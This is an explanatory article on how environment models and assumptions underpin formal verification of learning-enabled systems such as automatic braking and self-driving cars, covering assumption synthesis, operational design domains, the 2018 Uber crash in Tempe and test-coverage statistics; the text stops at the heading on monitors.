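# Modelling the environment when verifying learning-enabled systems

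## What is an environment model, and why does every guarantee depend on one?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes. A proof covers every case that a mathematical description allows, not just the cases someone thought to test. Verifying a machine that acts in the world requires two such descriptions, one of the machine and one of its surroundings. The second is called the environment model, and it may be a set of equations, a graph of possible situations or a computer program.

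The environment model is hardest to write for learning-enabled systems, which have at least one component, such as a neural network for vision, whose behaviour is learned from data. Designers often use machine learning because the surroundings are too complex and uncertain to program for by hand, and the same complexity makes those surroundings hard to describe mathematically.

The usual set-up has three inputs, which Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2020), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, label as follows:

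- S, a model of the system;
- E, a model of its environment;
- Φ (the Greek letter phi), the property that the system should have.

A program called a verifier combines S and E into a single model and looks for a way Φ could fail. If there is none, it returns "yes", and some tools also give a proof that other software can check. Otherwise it returns "no", usually with a counterexample, a step-by-step execution that ends by violating Φ. A "yes" means that S running together with E satisfies Φ, written S ∥ E ⊨ Φ. For systems as complicated as a self-driving car, the question is in general undecidable, so no algorithm is guaranteed to give an answer every time.

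### An automatic brake

Seshia and his co-authors illustrate the scheme with automatic emergency braking, which detects objects in front of a car and brakes to avoid a collision. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty manufacturers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States.

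In the example, S consists of a camera, a neural network that classifies what the camera records, a controller that decides when to brake, and the car's machinery. E is everything else that matters: other vehicles, pedestrians, objects on the road, and the driver, who is not part of the designed system. Φ is the requirement that the car keep a safe distance from the other vehicles, pedestrians and objects.

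S and E form a closed loop. When the controller brakes, the car slows, which changes the next image and therefore what the controller does next. Because of this loop, nobody can tell from the network's error rate alone whether the car is safe.

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) introduced this example in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* and gave numerical values for the environment. Their simulation had one stationary car on the road ahead. The approaching car started up to 60 metres away at up to 40 miles per hour, and Φ required the distance between the two to stay above zero. Radar measured distances exactly up to 30 metres. Beyond that, only the camera and its network could put the system into warning mode. They first ran the model with an imaginary classifier that was always right, then with one that was always wrong. Wherever the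 first run was safe and the second was not, the outcome depended on the network, so they searched that region for pictures that a real network, AlexNet, got wrong.

In one counterexample, the simulation began at 25 miles per hour, 40 metres from a stationary car. With that car in the middle of the road and the image dim, AlexNet failed to detect it, and the simulation ended in a collision. At the same speed but starting from 45 metres, a misclassification did no harm. In another failing case, at 27 miles per hour and 45 metres, the researchers moved the stationary car sideways in the image to a position where the network recognised it, and the collision no longer occurred.

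This method, falsification, only searches for failures, so finding none would not have proved the system correct. Dreossi and colleagues did not expect that anyone could prove models of this kind correct. Even a proof would have applied to a very simple environment, with one stationary obstacle and images that vary only in brightness and in the obstacle's position.

### States, choices and chances

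A state is a snapshot of everything an environment model tracks. For the brake, it might be the pair "25 miles per hour, 40 metres". *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) uses a traffic light with two states, red and green, and a transition from each to the other. A run is a sequence of states that follows the transitions.

A model is non-deterministic when a state has several possible successors and the model assigns no probabilities to them. Suppose the car ahead now moves, and at each step it may speed up, hold its speed or slow down. The verifier has to consider all three options at every step because the system does not control which one happens.

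Properties such as Φ describe whole runs, and engineers write them in temporal logic, a notation with operators for time. Three of them matter most here:

- "always" (G): G(distance > 0) holds if the car never touches the obstacle;
- "eventually" (F): F(speed = 0) holds if the car comes to a stop at some point, however late;
- "next" (X): G(obstacle detected → X brakes on) holds if every detection leads to braking one step later.

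A model satisfies such a formula only if every one of its runs does. That makes a convenient shortcut possible. Suppose that E allows everything the real environment can do, and more besides. Engineers call such a model an over-approximation. Then, as long as S itself is accurate,

runs of S in the real world ⊆ runs of S ∥ E ⊆ runs in which Φ holds,

and the proof carries over to the road. So E need not be realistic. It has to be generous enough. A modeller who does not know how drivers brake can let the car ahead lose any amount of speed in an instant, and a proof against that car also covers all the drivers who brake more gently.

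If the environment model E allows physically impossible behaviour, the verifier may return a spurious counterexample, such as one in which the car ahead goes from 45 miles per hour to a standstill instantly without hitting anything. Someone then has to read the counterexample, recognise that it is impossible, tighten E and run the verifier again.

Using probabilities lets a modeller rule out less by hand. In a Markov chain, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one square, the robot can choose to go east or southeast. If it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4. Fixing the choice in every state turns the MDP into a Markov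 chain.

The robot example also shows that a guarantee can depend on the type of model. If the robot keeps trying to go east, the probability that it is still in the same square after n attempts is 0.4ⁿ, which is 0.16 after two attempts and about 0.01 after five, so it eventually moves with probability 1. If the model instead lists only the two possible outcomes, "moves" and "stays", without their probabilities, it allows a run in which the robot stays put for ever, so the property "eventually moves" fails.

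In an environment model the choices may also belong to an adversary. A pedestrian at the kerb chooses whether to step out, say, and chance decides whether the tyres grip on a wet road. A guarantee then takes the form

minimum over all ways of choosing of Pr(Φ) ≥ p.

For the grid robot, one such claim is that it reaches its goal within ten steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever choices it makes.

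### How a correct proof can accompany a crash

These guarantees are all conditional. If the environment behaves as E allows, then Φ holds. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, writes this as Ψ ⇒ Φ, where Ψ (psi) is the environment assumption, the stated condition under which the guarantee holds. An implication is true whenever its "if" part is false, so if the car crashes in circumstances that Ψ excludes, the theorem is still true and its proof is still correct.

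For the same reason, a proof is easier to get when E is narrower, but it guarantees less. If nothing ever stands on the road in E, a car without brakes satisfies the collision property, and a verifier would correctly return "yes".

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues remind their readers that provable guarantees concern the model and not the actual system. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, by an IEEE working group (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), notes that designers cannot model what they do not know about, and so have to rely on expectations of what could happen. One practical consequence is that every assurance argument should state explicitly what it does not guarantee, as the workshop report *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) recommends.

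A modeller could easily leave out reflective clothing. The strips on a road worker's jacket make the wearer easier for human drivers to see, but according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), they may also hide the wearer from automatic braking. The institute tested three 2023 vehicles, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester, and Automotive Dive, a trade publication, reports that the strips hindered some of the systems. These were track tests, not failures of a formal proof. But an E that described each pedestrian only by position, speed and the light falling on them would have looked thorough, even though it could not represent the jacket.

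A modeller who adds the jacket afterwards cannot assume a single "worst" value of this variable for all cars. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that in night-time tests by AAA, the American motoring organisation, the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection.

Automatic braking is still useful overall, and the institute's earlier research found that it reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%. But that figure is an average over the conditions in which people happened to drive, and a fleet can have a good average even if the system fails every time in particular conditions.

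### Circuits and city traffic

For some systems, it is possible to list everything the environment can do to them. A cache coherence protocol keeps copies of the same data consistent across several processors. Its environment can affect it only by sending requests, such as reads and writes, and the designers decided what those requests are. A device driver, the software that links an operating system to a piece of hardware, is in a similar position. Seshia and colleagues count both among the traditional successes of formal verification because they have this well-defined interface. The verifier can let any request arrive at any moment, which is a crude but usually acceptable over-approximation that includes everything the environment can do.

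There is no such list for a car in city traffic. Seshia and colleagues divide this problem into three difficulties and give a principle for handling each.

| Difficulty | What goes wrong | Proposed principle |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown variables | Nobody can list everything that may affect the system | Introspective modelling |
| Fidelity | A model that allows too much produces too many spurious counterexamples | Probabilistic modelling |
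| Human behaviour | People vary, and models of them depend on the data and on the features chosen | Active data-driven modelling |

The unknown variables include the number of other road users as well as their intentions. Sensors such as lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances), which are the car's interface to the world, are also hard to model. In introspective modelling, engineers instead start from the system, its sensors and Φ, and an algorithm works out which conditions on the environment would be enough for Φ to hold. The car then monitors those conditions as it drives. Ideally the algorithm finds the weakest assumption, the one that excludes as little of the world as possible. In 2020, Seshia and colleagues described extracting such assumptions as feasible in very simple cases.

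Fidelity is how accurately a model reproduces the properties of the environment that matter for the claim being verified. Non-determinism worked well for chips, but Seshia and colleagues expect it to produce so many false alarms for a self-driving car that verification becomes useless. They give no counts, so this is a judgement from experience. They propose using probabilities where these can be estimated reliably and non-determinism everywhere else. Because the estimates may be wrong, a model should also represent their uncertainty, for instance as an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie within a range.

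Human behaviour has its own entry because people are both around the car and in it. The proposal is to model it in three stages. Experts first choose the model's structure, drawing on psychology. Data collected in advance then fill in the details. Finally, the system keeps updating the model at run time by observing people and interacting with them, which is why the approach is called "active". Early work of this kind used volunteers in driving simulators.

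The list changed between versions of the paper, which first appeared in July 2016. In the second version, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) proposed only introspection and data-gathering for modelling the environment, and discussed uncertain probabilities under learned components. By 2020 they had moved uncertain probabilities into environment modelling. A journal version, *Toward verified artificial intelligence*, followed in 2022.

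The principles also lead to different kinds of guarantee. With an introspective assumption, the guarantee keeps the strict form "if Ψ, then Φ". With a probabilistic model, it holds with probability at least p instead of always. If a model of drivers is learned from data, the guarantee also requires that drivers on the road resemble those in the data.

### Unknown numbers, unknown laws and unknown variables

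In his 2019 paper, Seshia separates three kinds of uncertainty about E, each harder to deal with than the one before. The brake example illustrates all three and why the difficulty increases.

1. Uncertainty about parameters. The modeller knows which variables matter and which law they follow, but not some number in the law. The car ahead slows at a constant rate a, for example, and a is unknown. Measurements can supply a value or a range, and the verifier can then check Φ for every a in the range.

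2. Uncertainty about dynamics. The variables are still the position and speed of the car ahead, but nobody knows the law. Its driver may brake in bursts, or brake and then change their mind. What is missing is now a whole rule of behaviour, and any finite set of recordings fits many rules that disagree about situations outside the recordings. The modeller can still retreat to an over-approximation and let the speed change in any way that physics permits. The proof, if there is one, remains valid, at the price of spurious counterexamples.

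3. Uncertainty about variables. The modeller does not know what belongs in the state at all. This includes the other two kinds, since nobody can know the law or the parameters of a variable that they have not thought of.

Seshia mainly separates parameters, for which he points to established estimation methods, from dynamics and variables, which he calls much harder. There is a good case for also separating dynamics from variables, because over-approximation doesn't help with a variable that the model leaves out. A model can allow pedestrians any speed and position and still omit the reflective strips on their clothing. More data may not help either, if nobody recorded what the pedestrians were wearing.

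The gap reaches into Φ as well. Seshia writes the requirement that an autonomous vehicle (AV) never collide as

G [ for every object o in Obj: dist(AV, o) > 0 ],

where Obj is the set of all objects in the environment. The formula is short and exact, but on a real road nobody can say what all the members of Obj are, so the car has no way to check at run time whether the property holds.

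## How can a guarantee cover variables that nobody listed?

In his 2019 paper on introspective environment modelling, Seshia proposes finding a condition on a system's sensor readings under which the system is safe. A car can check such a condition from its own readings, whereas it cannot check its distance to objects that nobody has listed. Suppose a driver in the next lane swerves because of a wasp. No model has to include the wasp, as long as the swerve shows up in the measured sideways speed of that driver's car.

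Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, reserves this method for the hardest case, where the agents and objects themselves are unknown. He recommends probabilistic programs for unknown parameters and models learned from data for unknown behaviour.

### From the world to the readings

The formal version uses four groups of variables:

- xₛ, the state of the system;
- xₑ, the state of the environment;
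- y, what the sensors report;
- z, the commands to the actuators, such as the brakes.

The requirement that people care about concerns xₛ and xₑ, and Seshia writes it Φ*. Since xₑ is unknown, engineers replace Φ* with a requirement Φ that mentions only xₛ, y and z. For collisions, the replacement covers only the objects that the sensors currently detect, and only a short time τ:

G[0, τ] [ for every object o in ObjSens(t): dist(AV, o) > 0 ],

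where ObjSens(t) is the set of objects detected at time t.

Seshia connects Φ with Φ* through a sensor model, Σ (sigma). He defines Σ as the set of all sequences of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment, because engineers don't know what xₑ consists of and so cannot map each state of the world to the readings it can produce. An environment is consistent with Σ if it produces only sequences from this set. Φ can legitimately replace Φ* only if, in every environment consistent with Σ, a system that satisfies Φ also satisfies Φ*.

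Given S, Σ and Φ, the problem is to find an assumption Ψ(xₛ, y, z) such that S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ.

Ψ should also be as weak as possible, since otherwise the assumption "false" would solve this. Seshia adds two requirements to make Ψ usable on the road. First, the time and memory needed to monitor Ψ should grow more slowly than the length of the run, and ideally not grow at all. Second, if Φ is going to fail, Ψ must fail well before it, so that the system has time to react, for instance by switching to a fallback mode with a weaker guarantee.

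### Five cars in the slow lane

In Seshia's main example, a self-driving car travels at 20 m/s (45 miles per hour) in the left lane, with nothing ahead of it. In the right lane is a slow-moving line of five cars, A to E, and any of them might pull out. The car's lidar has a range of 300 metres, which covers the whole scene, and Seshia assumes that it measures positions and speeds perfectly. He gives the car a braking distance of 40 metres and 2 seconds in which to stop. Its strategy is to drive straight on and brake when something moves into its path. The assumption he derives is

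G[0, Δ] ( v(A) < 1 and v(B) < 0.5 ),

where v is sideways speed in metres per second and Δ is the few milliseconds between two sensor samples. The car has to evaluate the conditions afresh at every sample. C, D and E are further away than the braking distance, so they may move sideways at any speed.

Seshia does not say how far ahead A and B are, but the limits imply it. Lanes are 3 metres wide and cars 2 metres, so two cars centred in neighbouring lanes are 1 metre apart. Car A, at 1 m/s, would cross that gap in 1 second, and car B, at 0.5 m/s, would take 2 seconds. At a constant 20 m/s, the self-driving car covers 20 metres in 1 second and 40 metres in 2, which puts A about 20 metres ahead and B about 40, ignoring the lengths of the cars and the forward motion of the slow lane.

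The stopping figures are inconsistent, though. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 40 metres in 2 seconds if it does not brake. Braking evenly to a standstill over that distance takes 4 seconds. The braking car reaches A's position after about 1.17 seconds instead of 1, so A's limit must drop to about 0.85 m/s. B must stay out of the lane for the full 4 seconds, which lowers its limit to 0.25 m/s. These errors matter little in an illustration, but they show that any error in the model of S carries over to the Ψ derived from it.

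Monitoring this Ψ is easy, since it takes two comparisons per sample once the car has estimated the speeds, but the warning can come too late. If A, 20 metres ahead, suddenly moves sideways at 2 m/s, Ψ fails at the next sample. But A is in the way half a second later and the car needs 40 metres to stop, so braking cannot prevent the collision. The car would have to steer away, or to have passed the line of cars more slowly.

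### Computing the assumption

Seshia found it tedious to derive these conditions by hand, even for such a small example. An algorithm can derive them for simpler models. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) presents such an algorithm for cars that hand control back to a driver when they can no longer guarantee correct behaviour.

The algorithm builds on reactive synthesis, in which a program constructs a controller from a temporal-logic specification, so nobody has to write the controller and then verify it. Synthesis is treated as a game in which, at each step, the environment chooses the inputs and the controller responds with outputs. The controller wins if the whole run satisfies the specification, and a specification is realisable if some controller wins whatever the inputs are. Deciding whether an arbitrary temporal-logic specification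 is realisable takes too much computation to be practical, so Li and colleagues use a restricted kind of specification called GR(1), which has the form "environment assumptions imply system guarantees".

If the specification is realisable, Ψ is simply "true". More often it is unrealisable, because the assumptions are missing or too weak. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. Compute a counterstrategy, which is a way for the environment to play that defeats every controller. Store it as a graph whose nodes are situations and whose edges are a move by the environment together with a permitted answer.
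2. Mark the failures. At a dead end, the controller has no permitted answer left. In a loop, the environment can keep the controller going round for ever, so that something that should eventually happen never does.
3. Merge each group of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node. The graph is now acyclic.
4. Choose T, the number of steps of warning required, and delete every node fewer than T steps from a failure.
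5. Give each edge a weight and find the minimum cut, the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates the starting situations from the failures.
6. Turn every edge in the cut into a clause of the form G(a → ¬X b), meaning that the inputs b never directly follow the situation a. Ψ is the conjunction of these clauses.
7. Add Ψ to the specification, synthesise a controller from the result, and build a monitor that raises an alarm as soon as a clause fails.

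Each clause concerns two consecutive steps, so the monitor only has to remember the previous one.

The weights decide where the cut falls. An edge leading straight into a failure costs 1. Any other edge costs

penalty × (steps to the nearest failure) / (number of moves open to the environment),

where the user sets the penalty. Dividing by the number of moves treats them all as equally likely, which Li and colleagues chose for ease of presentation. Multiplying by the number of steps makes an early alarm more expensive, because the driver then has to stay in control for longer.

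A test of the algorithm uses a road of ten squares, with odd numbers in one lane and even numbers in the other. Car A is automated and has to keep car B in sight. It can see two squares ahead unless another car blocks the view. A and a third car, C, can advance up to two squares per step, and B only one. The specification is unrealisable because C can get between A and B. If C is on square 5, B on 8 and A on 4 or 6, C can make A lose sight of B in one step.

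With T = 1, the algorithm returned three clauses. All of them apply when A is on square 4, B on 6 and C on 1, and they exclude these next positions:

| B moves to | C moves to |
|---|---|
| 8 | 5 |
| 6 (stays) | 3 |
| 6 (stays) | 5 |

The top row is the move into the situation just described, from which C can force the failure. If the other cars avoid all three combinations, A is guaranteed to keep B in sight. Otherwise, the driver gets an alarm at least one step before a possible failure.

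One step may not be much time. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds for drivers, so if a step lasted half a second, T would have to be between 2 and 5. The algorithm does not establish whether drivers can take over that quickly.

### Which assumption is the right one?

Many different assumptions can make a specification realisable, and Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, showed that there may be no single weakest one. In one of their examples, a system has to keep its output high until signal 1 arrives, or keep it low until signal 2 arrives. It is enough to assume that signal 1 will arrive, because the system can then hold its output high, or to assume that signal 2 will arrive, because it can then hold its output low. The weaker assumption that at least one of them will arrive is not enough, because the system has to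 choose between high and low before it knows which signal will arrive.

An assumption can be sufficient for a guarantee and still be a bad one. Chatterjee and colleagues describe a hardware controller that must eventually grant every request, but may not issue a grant directly after a "cancel" signal or another grant. The environment can block it by sending "cancel" forever. Assuming that "cancel" never comes makes the requirements achievable, but a controller built on that assumption would ignore the signal. A better assumption is that after each request, "cancel" eventually stops unless the controller has already issued a grant.

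They also rule out any assumption that the system itself can make false, because a controller could then satisfy "Ψ implies Φ" by breaking Ψ. For conditions on single moves, their algorithm computes every situation from which the controller and the environment could still meet the requirement if they cooperated, and forbids only the environment's moves out of that region. This is the smallest set of forbidden moves that keeps the requirement achievable without restricting the system, and computing it takes polynomial time. Finding a smallest assumption about what must happen again and again is NP-hard.

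The small example that Li and colleagues use to explain their algorithm has this problem. It has one input, x, and one output, y. The environment must make x false infinitely often. The controller must keep y false whenever x is false, yet make y true infinitely often. The environment wins by keeping x false for ever. The three clauses from the minimum cut forbid x to be false after any combination of x and y that the controller's rules permit. As long as the controller follows its rules, x therefore has to stay true from the second step on, which contradicts the original assumption. The repaired specification is realisable only because no environment can then satisfy both the new clauses and that assumption. Assuming that x is also true infinitely often would have worked, but a clause about two consecutive steps cannot express that.

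*Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the same defect in synthesised controllers for robots, and proposes auditing them for strategies that meet the specification without making the progress the designer intended. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn more generally that engineers may pick assumptions because they make synthesis succeed rather than because they describe the environment. Introspective modelling carries this risk by design. The limit of 1 m/s for car A is a condition the self-driving car needs, and only observing traffic can show how often other drivers comply.

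### When the sensors miss the decisive variable

Two stretches of road can produce identical sensor readings even though one is empty and the other has a pedestrian whom the sensors do not register. Ψ depends only on xₛ, y and z, so it has the same value on both. If Ψ holds, the car drives on and hits the pedestrian. If Ψ fails, the car has no guarantee on the empty road either. A better algorithm would not help, because nothing in the readings distinguishes the two roads.

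In the formal problem, the step from Φ to Φ* fails. An empty road can produce these readings, so they belong to Σ, and the road with the undetected pedestrian is therefore consistent with Σ. On that road, the car satisfies Φ, which covers only detected objects, but violates Φ*. To justify replacing Φ*, engineers therefore need both a list of possible readings and a claim about how the readings relate to the world, such as "the lidar detects every pedestrian within 300 metres". The lane-change example assumes such a claim. For some cars, the reflective strips in the insurance institute's track tests would make such a claim false.

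Seshia acknowledges that realistic sensor models are difficult, but expects them to be easier than environment models because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. That is plausible for range and measurement noise, which engineers can test in a laboratory. It is less convincing for missed detections, which depend on clothing, rain and glare, so a claim about them has to cover much the same unlisted variables as before. The method can handle the wasp, because the sensors can measure its effect, but not the jacket, which changes what they measure.

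### Is another variable worth adding?

Designers can also extend the model's perimeter, which is the set of environment variables it includes. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner (2011) ask when this is worthwhile.

One example is a driver-assistance system whose first priority is safety and whose second is to avoid braking. In a model without lanes, a car that ignores an obstacle warning may or may not crash, because the obstacle could be in the other lane, so neither "never brake" nor "brake after a warning" is better in every case. Once the model includes lanes, a warning means that the obstacle is in the car's own lane, and braking after a warning is the best choice.

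Even this strategy cannot guarantee safety, because a tyre may fail just after an obstacle appears. Damm and Finkbeiner therefore compare strategies instead of requiring one that always succeeds. One strategy "remorsefreely" dominates another if, for every sequence of disturbances, each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as some possible outcome of the other. They call a world model optimal if it has a strategy that stays dominant under every refinement of the model, and they give an algorithm that checks whether a model is optimal.

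Designers cannot use the algorithm to establish that no unlisted variable matters any more, because a refinement can only choose among behaviours that the existing model already allows. In both driving models, for example, the car becomes unsafe only after a warning. A pedestrian who triggers no warning contradicts these models, so the check never covers that case.

Adding a sensor is a different decision from adding a variable, and it is the one that helps with the two identical roads. Damm and Finkbeiner describe an aircraft approaching an airport in shear wind. An autopilot that can sense the shear wind breaks off the approach, while one that can't starts the approach and lands or crashes by chance. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) tests whether a system observes enough by comparing the best strategy that uses only the system's beliefs with the best one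 that has access to the truth. If they do equally well, the system is not missing anything it needs. Someone still has to write down a model of the truth for this comparison.

### Beyond small graphs

Seshia lists three limits of the algorithm. It stores the counterstrategy as an explicit graph, which becomes too large for big models. It works only if the world divides sensibly into discrete states, like the squares of the road, and its sensor model is highly simplified. In 2020, Seshia and colleagues still called extracting assumptions and turning them into run-time monitors "largely unsolved".

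Later work eases some of these limits. *Efficient Reactive Synthesis* (2024) works with logical formulas instead of an explicit graph. When no controller exists, its algorithm isolates a formula that captures the conflict, called an unrealisable core, and derives the missing assumption from it. In one example, the derived assumption is G(a → X ¬a), which means that the input a is never true twice in a row.

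*Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024) handles numeric inputs by dividing their infinite range into the cases that matter, so that "x < 2" and "x ≥ 2" become two Boolean variables, exactly one of which is true. The method constructs controllers rather than looking for assumptions, but the lane-change example would need a similar division of sideways speed at 1 m/s.

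Georgescu and colleagues address what to do after an assumption has failed. As *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out, a controller synthesised under an assumption gives no guarantee on runs that violate it. One of their examples is an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared connection, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the arbiter. When somebody did lock it, an earlier repair method dropped both the assumption and the rule that a locked arbiter grants no access. Georgescu and colleagues show that assuming the arbiter always eventually unlocks again is enough to preserve all four original guarantees. They found adaptations that kept every guarantee in all five of their case studies. However, the specifications are still Boolean, and the engineers had listed the lock as a variable from the start.

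## How does a system know that it has left the conditions it was verified for?

Engineers usually write the conditions down by hand. The operational design domain (ODD) is a list of conditions, such as place, weather and traffic, in which they intend a system to work. If they verify the system only under those conditions, the ODD becomes the environment assumption, and a program can check whether that assumption holds during operation.

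Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use an ODD with four conditions for a neural network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

1. The runway has distinctive markings.
2. Exactly one runway is in the right position for a landing. The aircraft is 0.08 to 3 nautical miles away from it, on a glide path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and at most 4 degrees to either side, and its roll, pitch and yaw are within set ranges.
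3. Nothing hides any part of the runway.
4. It is daylight and the weather is clear.

A list like this contains only the variables somebody thought of, and little about how they combine. For example, the right landing speed depends on weather and visibility. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) consider such dependencies almost impossible to define in advance. Dario and colleagues add that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot specify the domain fully, so the list tends to be weakest for machine-learning systems, which need it most.

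### Uber's crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, Uber restricted its tests in the area to mapped routes, speeds of up to 45 miles per hour, roads other than highways, and weather without heavy rain or snow, but allowed driving at night. The car met all these conditions, so a monitor that checked them would not have raised an alarm.

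According to the NTSB, the design of Uber's software "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software predicted an object's path partly from a goal that it assigned by class. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would follow that lane, but it assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extrapolate their movement, but only while it classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. It treated unknown objects as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software also ignored the object's earlier positions, which were the evidence that it was moving.

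| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately stationary and along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
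| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would therefore have been just early enough. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

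By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was too late to stop, and the software then delayed braking for another second because Uber had built in a delay to guard against false alarms. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, was looking at her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe, so the missing behaviour was only one of several causes.

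### Known and unknown hazards

The car's software reported no sensor or system failures that night. The international standard ISO 21448 deals with hazards of this kind, in which nothing breaks. ISO (2022), the International Organization for Standardization, calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality" and attributes such hazards to an inadequate specification or inadequate performance. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

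| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

A scenario is "unknown" if the developers' analysis omits it, even if it is common knowledge. For example, a team's analysis might omit people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

Developers can address a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or narrowing the ODD, and then test the result. They cannot write a test for a scenario that nobody has thought of, so ISO has them evaluate the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios before release and continue to observe the system in operation. *Automotive Industry Insights*, from the car-industry standards body ASAM, describes the aim as showing that further unknown and unsafe scenarios are sufficiently unlikely.

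Putting a low upper bound on the rate of hazardous events takes a great deal of driving. If the events occur independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the probability of seeing none in N miles is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN is about 3, so after N miles without an event, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 3/N. The self-driving car company Cruise had its first pedestrian injury after more than five million miles, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) released. Five million miles without such an injury show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 1.7 million miles.

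The calculation also assumes that future driving will have the same mix of conditions as past driving. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates how much the mix matters, using a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures gives an accuracy of 94%. With the numbers reversed, the result is 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the true accuracy is 90.7%.

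Wiesbrock therefore attaches probabilities to the ODD. An ontology, a structured list of the things that can occur and their properties, divides the domain into classes of situations. Engineers specify how often each property occurs and how properties depend on one another, and an algorithm calculates the probability of each class. Testers then draw cases according to these probabilities. The paper develops the method for automatic trains, with models of weather, track, signals and other traffic.

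The method also determines when testers can stop. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is p₀ and the true rate is half that. Wiesbrock's formula then requires about 32/p₀ test cases if testers accept a 5% risk of error in either direction. That is roughly 320,000 cases for a limit of one failure in 10,000, and more than three billion for one of the paper's examples, a system that may miss a person on the tracks once in 100 million cases. Even then, a situation that is missing from the ontology has no probability, so testers never draw it.

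### Limits on the world and limits of the data

An ODD describes the world in terms such as rain and road type, but a neural network receives only pixels. A dirty lens can spoil the image on a dry day, while light rain may hardly change it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods for recognising unfamiliar data at each stage of a system's development, and illustrates the mismatch with a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's ODD, whereas a rare European sign is inside it but may appear in too few training images. The network may also fail to learn a sign that the training data cover well.

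Dario and colleagues found the mismatch when they compared their ODD with 12,212 existing synthetic training images for the same landing task. Only 7,868, or 64%, met the condition on the aircraft's position and attitude. The researchers removed the rest before training.

Christensen and colleagues avoid writing the list first and build the domain from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point xᵢ. Around it they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. They combine these functions into

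α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x)),

and a condition x is inside the domain if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ. The same data always produce the same region, in whatever order they arrive, which makes the region easier to audit than one drawn by another neural network. The researchers set ζ using records they have held back, so that at most a chosen share of future conditions of the same kind fall outside. If they know that certain conditions do not belong, they shrink the nearby functions until α is low there.

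They tested the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose true domain they knew, using 622,110 anchor points for its vertical part and 385,925 for its horizontal part. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the domain were in fact inside it. But with ζ set to exclude at most 10% of conditions like those on record, the region contained only 59% of the valid test points for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because the records included no data from much of the domain.

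The method excludes gaps in the data better than a convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. When the researchers withheld one region of the vertical data, the convex hull of the remaining points wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points from the gap. The method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once the researchers had marked the gap as off limits.

Christensen and colleagues stress that the region covers where data are dense, not necessarily where the system is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the records still falls inside the region.

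### Three kinds of monitor

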